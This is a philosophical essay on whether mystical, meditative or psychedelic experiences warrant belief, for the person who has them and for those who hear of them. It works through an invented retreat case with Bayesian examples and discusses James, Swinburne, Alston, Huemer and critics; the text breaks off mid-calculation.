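# Personal insight and universal truth: what one person's experience can show about the world and about other people

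## What an insight claims, and why being helped by it differs from its being true

Some people come out of prayer, meditation, a serious illness or a drug session convinced that they have learned something important about their own lives, everybody's lives or the nature of the universe. Theologians have long argued over whether such an experience gives anyone a good reason to believe what it seems to reveal. The modern debate owes most to William James, the American psychologist and philosopher whose Edinburgh lectures appeared in 1902 as *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. Psychiatrists and psychologists have joined the debate since the early 2000s because psychedelics (drugs such as psilocybin, LSD and DMT that alter perception and the sense of self) fairly reliably cause such experiences.

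The more dramatic cases are usually called mystical experiences. In them, ordinary boundaries of self, time or space seem to fall away, and the person seems to meet a deeper reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism* includes the word "purportedly" in its definition, so that a reader can accept that mystical experiences happen without accepting that mystics really meet anything.

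An invented case will make the problem easier to handle. A woman spends a week at a silent meditation retreat. On the fifth evening something happens to her that lasts about twenty minutes, and she goes home with four convictions:

- "The boundary between me and the room vanished."
- "I avoid my brother out of shame."
- "Nobody has a lasting self."
- "The universe is made of consciousness."

She is equally sure of all four. Real people write very similar things. Jylkkä, Väyrynen and colleagues, in *Meditation and psychedelics facilitate similar types of mystical, psychological, and philosophical-existential insights* (2025), analysed 181 written accounts of the meditation or psychedelic experience that had mattered most to the writer. A 54-year-old meditator wrote that she was not separate but "in an energy soup". A 35-year-old woman had understood why she abused alcohol, and she stopped.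 A 33-year-old man concluded that "ultimate reality is just a pure present moment of consciousness". More than half of the meditators had been at a retreat or in a ceremonial space.

The four kinds of conviction also occur together. In *Learning from boundlessness*, Argyri, Fraser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 people who reported lasting changes after psychedelics. Changes in their understanding of themselves were reported by 79, in their understanding of others by 73, in their understanding of reality by 74, and in the boundary they saw between themselves and the world by 72. At least 28 of the 90 must therefore have reported all four. Because the researchers advertised for people with lasting changes and asked about each kind separately, the figures can't be used to estimate how common this is among people who take psychedelics.

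### What each claim would need

The woman's sentence about the room could mean that the boundary seemed to vanish or that it really did. The first claim is only about her experience. She is the best witness to that, and her report could be false only if she misremembered, lied or chose the wrong words. Anyone across the hall could have checked the second claim, and would have seen her sitting on a cushion with the boundary still there.

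The sentence about her brother makes a causal claim, that she has avoided him because she is ashamed. She has private evidence about this (what she felt when his name came up on her phone), but resentment, boredom or a long drive would also lead to unanswered calls, and a sister may remember the family quarrels better than she does. Dates would help distinguish between these causes. For example, if the calls stopped in the month she borrowed money from him, shame would become more likely relative to boredom.

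*Belief Now, True Belief Later*, a paper on psychedelic therapy, argues that beliefs about oneself can become self-fulfilling prophecies, since people partly shape the facts about themselves. The woman may ring her brother and so stop being someone who avoids him. Her belief can help change what she becomes in this way, but it can't change why she failed to ring last March.

"Nobody has a lasting self" is a claim about some eight billion people, but she has observed only her own mind. She lost the sense of a self for just twenty minutes, and the self may still have been there unnoticed. Testing the claim would require first defining a lasting self, perhaps as a soul, a stable character or continuous memory, and then finding out whether other minds are like hers in that respect. Her conviction is also close to a Buddhist teaching, which she may well have heard at the retreat.

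The last sentence expresses a metaphysical belief, meaning one about the basic nature of reality. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) stated the main positions plainly for a questionnaire in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*. Idealism holds that mind or consciousness is the one primary reality and that material things derive from it. Materialism holds that the physical is primary and that the mind has an entirely material explanation. Panpsychism holds that mind is a fundamental quality of everything, living or not. Her sentence sounds like idealism, though a panpsychist could probably agree with it too. Idealists and materialists mostly expect the same instrument readings, and both expect some meditators to talk as she does afterwards. So philosophers tend to argue the matter on other grounds, such as which view can account for both minds and matter while leaving the least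 unexplained.

In practice, people shift from one kind of claim to another within a sentence. Two raters sorted the accounts for Jylkkä and colleagues using a written codebook. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 on whether an account contained an insight of unity, but only 0.36 on whether it contained one about the nature of reality. The researchers also found it hard to tell, for some remarks about value, whether the writer meant "this matters to me" or "this matters".

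### One feeling of certainty

James gave the standard description of such states in the chapter on mysticism, now online as the Gifford Archives' *Lectures XVI and XVII*. He proposed four marks. The first is ineffability, which means the person says that no words can adequately describe the state. The second is noetic quality, which means the state seems, to the person in it, to be knowledge, an insight into truths that reasoning had not reached. The third is transiency, since the state rarely lasts beyond an hour or two. The fourth is passivity, the feeling that one's own will is suspended or even that a superior power has taken hold. For James, the first two are enough to make a state mystical, and the other two are usual.

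The first two are in tension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if what the woman met is wholly beyond words, it is hard to see how it could be evidence for any claim. Classical mystics typically made the milder claim that language could not capture all of the experience. The woman did come home with four clear English sentences, but how they relate to the part she cannot put into words is a separate question.

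James defined noetic quality by how a state seems to the person in it. In 1960 the philosopher W. T. Stace adopted the idea under the name "sense of objective reality" and insisted that the certainty is part of the experience, not a conclusion the mystic draws afterwards. *Psychedelic Epistemology* (Cole-Turner, 2021) traces the idea from James through Stace into the questionnaires that psychedelic researchers use today. A high score therefore shows that someone felt certain they had met ultimate reality, but not whether they had.

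*Metacognitive Feelings of Epistemic Gain* (Seragnoli, Picard and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why the same feeling can attach to a thought about one's brother and a thought about the universe in the same evening. It places the noetic quality in a family of feelings that accompany ordinary thinking, such as having a name on the tip of one's tongue. In this model, a person working something out tracks their progress, partly unconsciously, and an "aha" marks the end of the search when it seems to have succeeded. The paper classes this as a feeling of "epistemic gain", roughly the feeling of having come to know something. If the model is right, the feeling accompanies the end of a search, whatever the search was about. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper describes research on psychedelics and this sort of self-monitoring as in its infancy.

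James had noticed something similar with nitrous oxide, the anaesthetic gas. People inhaling it feel that they are seeing deeper and deeper truths. Any words they remember after it wears off prove to be "the veriest nonsense", yet they still feel that the words had a profound meaning.

### Truth, warrant and benefit

An experience is veridical if it presents things as they are. Warrant is what makes a belief reasonable to hold as true, as opposed to pleasant or useful. A warranted belief can still be false. Someone who reaches for a bowl marked "sugar" has warrant for thinking it contains sugar, even if it contains salt, as it does in the example that opens the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021).

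A belief can also be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells Alvin Goldman's story of Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and looks at one of the few real ones. His experience is accurate and his belief is reasonable, but he does not seem to know that he is looking at a barn, because almost any other barn he looked at would have fooled him. Some philosophers, including Alvin Plantinga, use "warrant" to mean the property that turns a true belief into knowledge. Henry lacks warrant in that sense, though he has it in the wider sense.

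A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the warrant an experience would otherwise give a belief. Salty coffee is a defeater for the belief about the sugar. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. If the woman finds an old letter telling her brother that she is furious with him and will not call again, the letter counts directly against shame. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the belief's ground does not support it. A widget that looks blue under a blue lamp may well be blue, but its looking blue is no longer a reason to think so.

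Suppose the retreat's teacher had spoken every evening about consciousness as the ground of all things. Timmermann and colleagues found that people who had felt emotionally in step with the others at a psychedelic ceremony tended to move further from materialism afterwards, and that this tendency was stronger in people inclined to conform. Nobody has shown that silent retreats have the same effect. If they do, the woman has reason to wonder whether the mood of the group helped persuade her, but no reason yet to think that consciousness isn't the ground of all things. This defeater could itself be defeated, for example if she had slept through the talks.

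Benefit means an improvement in mood, health, conduct or sense of meaning, whether or not the beliefs that go with it are true. In *Introduction to Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby discusses what he calls the Comforting Delusion Objection, the worry that psychedelic therapy may relieve dying patients by giving them false beliefs about reality. Someone can raise this objection while accepting that the patients benefit, because it depends on the possibility that false beliefs can be beneficial.

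There may be a simpler reason why being helped by an insight differs from its being true, which is that changed beliefs may not be enough to make people better. Blaise (2026) argues in *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for* that loosening or revising beliefs could as easily worsen distress as relieve it, and that patients also need a shift towards positive feeling. On that view, two people could form the same new belief about the universe and only one of them be much improved.

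### Three questions about one evening

There are three questions to decide about the woman's story: whether she is warranted in her belief, whether the people she tells are warranted in believing it too, and whether she is better off. People who hear the story tend to give a single verdict on it, for or against.

Her husband did not have the experience, and how far he can rely on her word varies from claim to claim. He can accept what she says about the room, since she has no motive to invent it. About the brother he may have evidence of his own, and the brother may have more. About the universe he has only her report and whatever he already thought. In *Therapeutic benefit versus epistemic risk* (2025), Borkel, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues list the different grounds on which people accept beliefs. In two of their everyday examples, a person may reasonably think that a food disagrees with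 her after several bad evenings, or that a restaurant is excellent because several friends recommend it independently. They put a conviction that some divine source has revealed one's purpose in life in a separate category. They worry that an experience can be so vivid that the person mistakes this last sort of evidence for the first. James held that mystical states have authority over those who have them and over nobody else, which is one way to answer the first two questions differently.

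Knowing what the woman believes does very little to settle whether she is better off. In the survey by Argyri and colleagues, 58 of the 90 participants rated their transformation as positive, 22 as mixed and 4 as negative, and 40 reported unexplained fear or anxiety at some point afterwards. *Navigating groundlessness* is an interview study of people in distress after a psychedelic experience had upset their whole picture of reality. The woman might ring her brother and sleep well for the first time in years while being wrong about the universe, or she might be right about it and spend a bad winter unable to feel that the furniture is real.

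### How much an experience weighs

Warrant comes in degrees, and probability theory offers a way to measure how much a piece of evidence adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the likelihood ratio as follows:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. To account for new evidence, we multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

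Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in 98 of every 100 kitchen fires, and also on 49 of every 100 mornings when somebody makes toast and nothing is on fire. At breakfast, the alarm is then twice as likely to sound if there is a fire as if there isn't. If the odds of a fire were 1 to 10,000 before it sounded, they are now 2 to 10,000, so a fire is still very unlikely. Suppose that at three in the morning, when nobody is making toast, the alarm sounds without a fire on only one night in a thousand. It is now 980 times as likely to sound if there is a fire, so the same starting odds rise to 980 to 10,000, or about one chance in eleven. The same noise is stronger evidence at night because false alarms are rarer then. A louder siren would be better evidence only if it were louder for fires than for toast.

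An overwhelming experience is weak evidence for a claim if the person would probably have had it even if the claim were false, and a faint one can be strong evidence if hardly anything else would have produced it.

For the claim about the room, the ratio is high because people seldom say sincerely that a boundary seemed to vanish when nothing of the kind seemed to happen. For the claim about the brother, a psychologist could at least try to estimate the ratio by collecting sudden convictions about motives and comparing them with diaries and relatives' memories. The ratio is harder to estimate for the claim about the universe. Suppose a week of silence and evening talks would leave three people in ten with the woman's conviction whether or not the universe is made of consciousness. The ratio is then 1, and her certainty, however intense, isn't evidence either way. Suppose instead that meditation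 lets people perceive that the universe is conscious if it is, so that six in ten would reach her conviction in a conscious universe and three in ten otherwise. The ratio is then 2, as with the alarm at breakfast. Nobody has measured either rate, and nobody can observe a universe of the other kind to compare them.

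## The view that an experience should be trusted until there is reason to doubt it

A person who refused to trust any source until it had passed an independent test could never believe anything, because each test relies on a source that would also need testing. Nobody has measured how often eyesight is right without using eyesight. An optician can test it, but has to look at the results. Touch can confirm that a table is where it appears to be, but somebody may then ask why we should trust touch. In *The Argument from Religious Experience*, Mawson (2012) argues to Oxford students that without a rule of initial trust, they would have to doubt everything.

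The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1953 that if people may start by trusting how things look, they may also start by trusting how things seem in prayer or meditation, unless someone can say why the two differ. He observed that we accept what people claim to perceive unless we have positive grounds to think them deluded. He thought it inconsistent to hold mystics to a stricter rule, at least where they agree with one another. Burns (2016) quotes the passage in *The appearance of God*.

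People often catch and correct mistakes of eyesight, but mostly by looking again, as Losin (1987) points out in *Experience of God and the Principle of Credulity*. A walker sees a bear on a far hillside, goes closer and finds a stump. The second look overrules the first only because the walker trusts it. Critics still object that nobody can check a mystical claim even in this way, but they can't complain that eyesight has passed an independent test that mysticism has failed.

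### Swinburne's two principles

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne built an argument for God on this idea in *The Existence of God* (1979, revised in 2004). His principle of credulity holds that things are probably as they seem, unless there is special reason for doubt, which the doubter has to supply. He applies it to memory and introspection as well as to the senses. Swinburne's *Religious Experience and the Existence of God* uses his own lecture as an example. If you seem to see him leaning on the lectern, you probably do, unless you wake up and find it was a dream, or someone shows you that the lectern is a hologram.

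That principle helps only people who have had an experience of God themselves. To persuade anyone else, Swinburne needs a second principle, as Imperfect Cognitions' *The Epistemology of Religious Testimony* (2015) explains. His principle of testimony holds that what people tell us is probably true unless there is reason to doubt it. He defends it in the same way as the first, arguing that without it we would have to stop believing that the Earth is millions of years old, or that there was an earthquake in Turkey, until we had checked for ourselves.

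If both principles are true, the universe probably is made of consciousness, since it seemed that way to the woman at the retreat. When she tells her husband how it seemed, it probably did seem that way to her, so he now has some reason to believe the same thing about the universe. Burns rejects both principles. He argues on other grounds that religious experiences are evidence for the people who have them, but he denies that hearing about one gives the listener the same evidence, so the husband may reasonably disagree with his wife.

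### Trying the rule on the woman's fourth claim

The principle of credulity may not cover "The universe is made of consciousness". Swinburne's everyday examples are of something being present, such as a table, and her sentence is a theory about everything there is. But he extends the principle to experiences of "Ultimate Reality", and he recognises a kind of awareness that involves no sensations. Sanderson (2025), in *Arguments from Religious Experience*, illustrates this with Swinburne's own comparison to being aware of which way up your hand is when it is behind your back. Whether the principle covers her claim therefore depends on how she came to believe it, which she may no longer remember. If it simply seemed to her, during those twenty minutes, that everything was consciousness, the principle applies. If the boundary seemed to vanish and she worked out the rest on the drive home, the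 principle covers only the experience of the boundary vanishing, and she needs an argument for the rest.

Suppose it did seem so at the time. Swinburne allows four kinds of special consideration that could still defeat her belief.

**The conditions or the person may be unreliable.** Swinburne's examples include LSD, though he adds that most people who report religious experiences had not recently taken drugs. An insight from a psychedelic session is therefore open to doubt unless the person can show that a drug that distorts ordinary perception leaves their sense of ultimate reality intact. Suppose the woman had taken no drugs. In the same twenty minutes, the boundary between her and the room still seemed to vanish, and anyone across the hall could see that it hadn't. If she took that literally, her state misled her on the one matter other people could check. She could answer that she only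 lost track of where she ended, and that this is no more an error than losing track of time.

**Similar claims, made in similar circumstances, may have turned out false.** There is reason to doubt a man who says he can taste which side of a hill a wine came from if earlier tasters who said the same failed blind tests. Nobody has run a test that could disprove a claim about what the universe is made of, so the woman has no such record against her, but this does little to support her claim.

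**Other evidence may make it very improbable that the thing was there.** *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism* (Jäger, 2017) reports that Swinburne regards this as the only serious threat to his argument for God and spends much of his book trying to meet it. He argues that the existence of the universe, its order and beauty, the existence of conscious beings, their needs and the reports of miracles each make God's existence somewhat more probable. He thinks that these arguments leave God's existence no longer very unlikely, so religious experiences can tip the balance. The woman has made no comparable case for idealism. If the arguments for materialism are as good as materialists believe, her conviction fails at this step, however vivid her experience was.

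**The thing may have been there without causing the experience.** Swinburne replies that God, if he exists, is everywhere and takes part in every causal process, including those in the brain, so any experience that seems to be of God really would be of God. The woman can make a similar reply. If the universe is made of consciousness, so are her neurons, the cushion and the teacher's evening talks, and whatever caused her experience was consciousness. But consciousness would then also be the cause of a toothache. The reply shows that a natural cause wouldn't refute her, but it doesn't make her experience more likely if she is right than if she is wrong.

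Jäger adds an objection from probability theory, adapted from an argument by the philosopher Roger White. Suppose, as before, that a week at the retreat would bring six people in ten to her conviction if the universe is conscious and three in ten if it isn't. Suppose also that she arrived giving idealism one chance in ten. After the experience, the probability that she is right is:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.18

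So the probability of her claim has risen from 10% to about 18%. The probability of the rival story, that the universe isn't made of consciousness but will come to seem so to her, has also risen, from 27% (0.9 × 0.3) before the retreat to about 82% after it. An experience can never count against the hypothesis that one is about to be fooled into having it, because the experience is certain to happen if that hypothesis is true.

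The same is true of seeing one's own hands. People can trust their eyes because they were already almost certain that they were not brains in vats being fed pictures of hands. A defender of Swinburne could accept this and say that the principle of credulity describes that prior confidence. The defender would then have to argue how much confidence people should start with for each kind of experience.

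### Alston's practices

The American philosopher William Alston argued for trusting whole ways of forming beliefs, whereas Swinburne argued for trusting individual experiences. In *Perceiving God* (1991), Alston used the term "doxastic practice" for a socially established way of forming and correcting beliefs. Sense perception is one such practice, as when a visual experience leads a person to believe that there is a lake ahead.

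Each practice includes what Alston called an overrider system, a set of background beliefs that people use to check new ones. The driver who remembers about mirages stops believing in the lake. Christians check beliefs such as "God is now appearing to me" against scripture, doctrine and lessons from earlier mystics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Teresa of Avila, a sixteenth-century Spanish nun who wanted to know whether an experience came from God or the Devil. She considered its effects on conduct and character, how vivid the memory remained, whether it agreed with scripture and whether her superiors in the Church confirmed it.

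Alston then asked how anyone could show that a practice is reliable. To defend eyesight, for example, we might point out that predictions based on it usually come true, but we check those predictions by looking. He called an argument epistemically circular if it takes some of its premises from the source it is defending, and he concluded that nobody can defend any basic practice without this circularity. He also drew on a warning from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid that trusting logic without proof while demanding proof that the senses are reliable arbitrarily favours one source over another.

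Turri (2008), in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston’s Perceiving God*, sets out the rest of the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. It is reasonable in practice to take part in a socially established practice, since people who dropped it for another would be no better placed to show that the new one was reliable.
2. If it is reasonable to take part, it is reasonable to regard the practice as reliable, because taking part means treating its results as true.
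3. That verdict stands if the practice gives itself significant support, does not contradict itself massively and does not clash widely with a more firmly established one.
4. The Christian practice meets these conditions, so beliefs formed in it are likely to be true.

Both philosophers who rejected Alston's conclusion and those who shared his religion could admire his method. In *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, Adams (1994) called the theory "the best general framework for epistemology that I have seen".

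It offers the woman less than Swinburne does. After one retreat she hardly belongs to a practice, and if she joins her teacher's tradition she has to accept its corrections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many Buddhist traditions do not claim to experience a reality beyond the senses. They aim to see that ordinary things are impermanent and depend on conditions. A teacher from one of these traditions might agree that nobody has a lasting self but advise her to let go of the belief that the universe is conscious.

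Turri objects to the second step. A way of forming beliefs may last because it comforts people or makes them money. His harshest example is nineteenth-century slaveholders, whose financial interests helped sustain the belief that Black people were naturally inferior. Alston agreed that the practical case for taking part in a practice is not evidence that it is reliable. He argued instead that a participant who denied the practice's reliability would be like someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it is".

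Turri sees no such absurdity. An observer can grant that people have every practical reason to form beliefs in some way and still hold that most of those beliefs are false. It is less clear that a participant can do the same. A man who believes that God has forgiven him because of what he experienced in prayer, but who also says that prayer is no guide to such things, seems inconsistent. But even if consistency requires him to think that prayer is reliable, it doesn't follow that prayer is reliable.

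Alston himself had retreated from his practical argument by then. In *What's the Question?*, Plantinga (1995) objected that Alston's question about practical rationality was ambiguous, and on one reading too easy to answer, since anyone who already believes a practice is reliable will find it rational to use it. In *Reply to Critics*, Alston (1995) answered that he had never meant a standard so subjective that people who believed their heads were made of glass would be rational to wear football helmets all day. But he also said he was now disposed to "ditch" the practical argument for something simpler. He held that people have to start from the practices they find themselves committed to, because they have nothing more basic to appeal to. They can refine these practices, and may occasionally have to abandon one so that the rest fit together. This allows a Christian to start from prayer and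 a Buddhist from meditation, but it doesn't entitle either of them to infer that a practice is reliable from the fact that they take part in it.

### Seemings without religion

The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends a secular version of the idea, called phenomenal conservatism. His Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Phenomenal Conservatism*, says that if something seems true to a person and she has no reason to doubt it, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. This is a weaker claim than Swinburne's "probably". The rule also covers intuitions, such as that nothing can be completely blue and red at once.

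For Huemer, a seeming is an experience, and it can persist without the belief. A stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. Burns complains that Swinburne sometimes treats a seeming as a belief, or an inclination to believe, so that a person could gain evidence merely by being more dogmatic. Someone utterly convinced, for no reason, that a Great Pumpkin returns every Halloween would then have excellent evidence for it. On Huemer's account, the woman's present certainty adds nothing to her case, which rests on how things appeared to her on the cushion, or how they appear when she thinks about it now.

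His most ambitious argument is that rejecting the rule is self-defeating. He claims that every belief that might be justified, including the belief that seemings justify nothing, rests directly or through other beliefs on how something seems. The philosopher Laurence BonJour answered that some seemings might justify beliefs while others don't. If so, a critic can trust eyesight and arithmetic without initially trusting an insight about the cosmos.

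Peter Markie tested the rule by imagining a man who looks at a walnut tree and to whom it just seems that the tree was planted on 24 April 1914. Huemer accepts that the man would have some justification if he knew nothing relevant, but says any real person knows that you can't tell a tree's planting date by looking at it. He says much the same of someone to whom it just seems that one religion is true and that its opponents should die. Real people know that religions conflict and that upbringing tends to decide which one a person believes. The most general defence of trusting appearances therefore gives very little support to a religious belief based only on its seeming true, once the believer knows what most adults know.

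Seemings that come from wishes or prior beliefs are harder to deal with. In another of Markie's cases, a pebble looks like gold to two prospectors, one of whom has learned to recognise gold while the other badly wants to find some. Susanna Siegel describes Jill, who decides for no good reason that Jack is angry. Because she believes this, his neutral face looks angry to her, which seems to confirm her belief. If seemings justify beliefs whatever their source, Jill's groundless belief has produced its own support.

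Huemer and his allies reply that Jill doesn't know any of this. Jack looks angry to her, and she has no reason to think she is misperceiving him. They separate the belief from the person. They say Jill may be at fault for how she came to see him that way, and she may not *know* that he is angry, but given how he looks to her, it would be odd for her to believe anything else. This is a fair description of Jill's situation, but it makes justification rather easy to get, since the greedy prospector has as much of it as the expert until he notices his greed.

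Both sides agree that once Jill learns where the look of anger came from, she has an undercutting defeater and should stop relying on that look. The woman at the retreat is closer to this position, since she knows what the teacher's evening talks were about. Even without deciding between Siegel and Huemer, she can see that she should ask whether she would have had the same insight after a week of talks about atoms.

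### Failing to find God

In *The Principle of Credulity and Religious Experience* (Martin 1986), the American philosopher and atheist Michael Martin argued that the principle of credulity should also apply to experiences of absence. If we have reason to think something is present when it seems to be, we should also have reason to think it is absent when it seems to be. Many people have tried to experience God and failed. Martin thought the two kinds of experience lead, at best, to a stalemate.

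Swinburne replied that the cases are different. If there seems to be a table in the room, there probably is one. But the appearance that there is no table is a reason to believe there isn't one only for someone who has looked everywhere and would have seen a table if it were there. Nobody, he argued, knows where to look for God or what it takes to see him. Martin agreed, but said that this ignorance should undermine the positive principle as well as the negative one.

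The Hong Kong philosopher Kai-Man Kwan (2013) defends Swinburne with a story about shooting stars. Several people watch the sky all night and see none, while someone else sees one by chance while glancing out of a window. We believe the person at the window. Kwan argues that an experience may be hard to obtain without being likely to mislead those who have it.

Some invented numbers show why it matters how often people imagine shooting stars. Suppose one person reports a shooting star and ten others see nothing. Each person has a one in twenty chance of seeing a star that falls, and a one in a thousand chance of imagining one when none fell. The sighting multiplies the odds that a star fell by 50, and the ten failures together multiply them by about 0.6, so the odds still rise about thirtyfold. But if people imagined shooting stars as often as they saw real ones, the sighting would not be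 evidence that a star fell. Kwan is right about shooting stars because false sightings of them are rare, but nobody knows whether false experiences of God are also rare.

He also argues that God, being a person, can choose whom to meet. He imagines a secret agent in wartime who appears to only one man, and says the agent's secrecy is no reason to think the man imagined him. Other people, Kwan suggests, may suppress a sense of God because it would force them to change their lives. This may be true of some people, but it is unlikely to be true of the devout monks Sanderson mentions, who prepare all their lives for an experience that never comes, while some atheists have one without preparing. Swinburne can say that God chose not to appear to the monks. But if God rarely appears even to people who seek him, his existence gives us less reason to expect religious experiences.

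The woman can't easily use this reply, since a universe made of consciousness need not be a person who picks and chooses. On the figures used earlier, four in ten of the others who sat in the same hall for the same five evenings would go home unconvinced if she is right, and seven in ten if she is wrong. Each unconvinced person therefore multiplies the odds of her claim by four-sevenths. Her own experience doubled those odds, so two unconvinced people who made up their minds independently would more than cancel its effect.

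### Kwan's wider argument

Kwan doesn't rely only on such episodes. In his 2011 book he replaces Swinburne's word "credulity" with "critical trust". Wiebe reports in *The Rainbow of Experiences, Critical Trust, and God* that Kwan found Swinburne's word too incautious. Kwan gives more weight to types of experience that many people have repeatedly and can describe within one coherent set of ideas, and he argues that experience of God is one of these. He also considers experiences of nature, the self, other people, morality, beauty and intellectual life. If belief in God makes good sense of all these together, he argues, that counts in its favour, though later evidence could overturn it.

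This makes it harder to dismiss the belief by pointing to brain activity during a mystical state, since most of the evidence now comes from elsewhere. It also makes any single experience count for less. *Can Religious Experience Provide Justification for the Belief in God?* (Kwan, 2013) concludes that the argument from religious experience is unlikely to be conclusive but should not be dismissed. A similar case for the woman's belief that the universe is conscious would have to include both her twenty minutes of meditation and the thousands of ordinary mornings when the kettle seemed to be just steel.

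## The view that a revelation has authority only for the person who had it

Swinburne's two principles would make the woman's husband a believer at second hand. Plenty of people would rather let her keep her conviction about the universe and let him ignore it. James gave the best-known defence of that arrangement towards the end of his lecture on mysticism. He spoke mostly as an outsider, and told his audience that his own constitution shut him out of mystical states almost entirely. When he asked whether such states have any authority, he answered in three parts:

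1. Well-developed mystical states usually have absolute authority over the people who have them, and have a right to it.
2. Nobody else has a duty to accept their revelations uncritically.
3. Their existence ends the claim of ordinary consciousness, which relies on the senses and the understanding, to be the only judge of what people may believe.

### What a listener owes

In the third part of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had already argued that others need not believe a man who says that God has spoken to him. If the man means in a dream, he is only saying that "he dreamed that God spake to him". Listeners who know that dreams mostly have natural causes, such as earlier thoughts or a high opinion of one's own godliness, need not believe more than that. According to Hobbes, a man who reports a vision or a voice has dreamed between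 sleeping and waking without noticing that he dozed off, and a man who claims inspiration has a strong desire to speak, or a strong opinion of himself, for which he can give no natural reason. Hobbes accepted that God can speak in all these ways, but he argued that a person who claims this has happened may be mistaken or lying.

He also thought that nobody can believe on command. A king can stop his subjects from voicing their doubts, but they will still believe whatever their reason persuades them to.

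Hobbes said that people God speaks to directly may understand well enough how he does it, but that it is hard, if not impossible, for anyone else to know. He also argued that dreams usually come from earlier thoughts. If this gives a dreamer's neighbours a reason to doubt his revelation, it gives him one too, since he knows this as well and is the person most likely to remember what he was thinking about at bedtime. The neighbours' only additional reason for doubt is that he may be lying.

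Hobbes held that people could recognise a true prophet only if he both performed miracles and taught no religion other than the established one. He cited a biblical story in which a king of Israel consults 400 prophets about a war and only one is genuine, and a second in which a prophet fools a fellow prophet with a false message from God. Hobbes concluded that because miracles had ceased, no private person could now prove a revelation, and Christians should rely on scripture.

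Scripture, however, consists largely of what God is supposed to have told other people. The political writer Thomas Paine argued in *The Age of Reason* (1794) that even if God has revealed something to one person, who tells a second, who tells a third, "it is revelation to the first person only, and hearsay to every other", so nobody else is obliged to believe it.

Hearsay can still be good evidence. Most people, for example, know their own date of birth only by hearsay. Paine's argument shows that a listener may withhold belief without disobeying God, which mattered a great deal in 1794, but it does not establish how much the listener has learned.

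James gave a different reason why outsiders need not accept a mystic's revelation. He thought mystical states and paranoia both come from a region of the mind below ordinary awareness. Like a mystic, a paranoid patient finds enormous importance in tiny events, discovers new meanings in familiar texts and hears voices that send him on missions, but the meanings are dreadful and the powers hostile. An outsider therefore has to test whatever comes from that region against the rest of experience, just as people test what comes from the senses. Agreement among mystics creates at most a presumption in their favour, and James thought they agreed less than he had first suggested.

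### What the mystic may keep

James gave two reasons for leaving the mystic's own belief alone. One is that force doesn't work. If we throw a mystic into a prison or a madhouse, he said, the mystic will usually only cling to his beliefs more stubbornly. In a footnote he mentions John Nelson, who was jailed for preaching Methodism and wrote that he rested as well on bare boards as on a bed of down. James also asked what right the majority has to make a man live in another way if he has found a truth he can live by. Paine had made a similar plea in his dedication, arguing that anyone who denies others the right to an opinion enslaves himself to his present one, because he gives up the right to change it. These are good arguments for toleration, but they have no bearing on whether Nelson was right, because people also cling stubbornly to falsehoods.

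James's other reason is that mystics have the same kind of evidence as people who believe in tables, since a mystical state presents its object as directly as the senses present a table. He concluded that the mystic is "invulnerable". But nobody gives even eyesight absolute authority, and people overrule it when they think they may be seeing a mirage. A paranoid patient also experiences his enemies as directly as the mystic experiences God. James brought up paranoia to explain why outsiders should be careful, but a mystic who knew about paranoia would have the same reason to be careful about himself.

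James's account of mystical feeling raises another difficulty for the woman's claim about the universe. He held that the feeling of enlargement and union has no specific intellectual content, so people can combine it with very different philosophies. He said that we have no right to use its prestige to support a particular belief, and his first example was absolute idealism, roughly the view that everything belongs to a single mind. The woman came home with a very similar belief. On James's account, she may speak with authority about the feeling, and perhaps about a general sense that the world contains more than she had supposed, but the claim that the universe is made of consciousness came from her or her teacher, not from the feeling.

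### The end of a monopoly

James became convinced through his own experiments with nitrous oxide that normal waking consciousness is only one type, that entirely different types lie close by, and that no account of the universe can be final if it disregards these other types.

In the lecture, James argued that mystical states add meaning to what the senses report, as love and ambition do, and do not usually contradict it. He thought no set of facts could support a rationalist's denial of this further meaning. Mystical states, he suggested, might be windows onto a wider world. Mystics see different things through them, but he didn't consider this a problem, because the wider world might be as mixed as this one, with counterfeit experiences as well as valid ones. He said these states offer hypotheses that we may ignore but cannot refute.

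The existence of other kinds of consciousness shows that the waking kind isn't the only one, but not that the others are ever accurate. Dreaming is another kind of consciousness, and people don't rely on it for everyday facts. James also made mystical claims sound more compatible with ordinary beliefs than some of them are. For example, the claim that nobody has a lasting self contradicts what most people believe.

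James did give the woman's husband a reason not to treat her claim about the universe as impossible. This matters because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. But the husband could still start by giving her claim one chance in three or one in a billion, and James gave no way to choose between them.

### One evening, weighed by two people

Suppose the woman and her husband both gave her claim a probability of 1% before the retreat. Suppose also that a person at such a retreat has a 30% chance of an experience like hers if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. Her likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability of the claim rises to:

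(0.01 × 0.3) ÷ (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 2.9%

Her husband has only her report. He thinks that she would tell him about such an experience 90% of the time if she had one. He also thinks there is a 5% chance that she would report one if she hadn't, perhaps because she got carried away or wanted to justify the fee. He has to allow for both ways in which he could come to hear the story:

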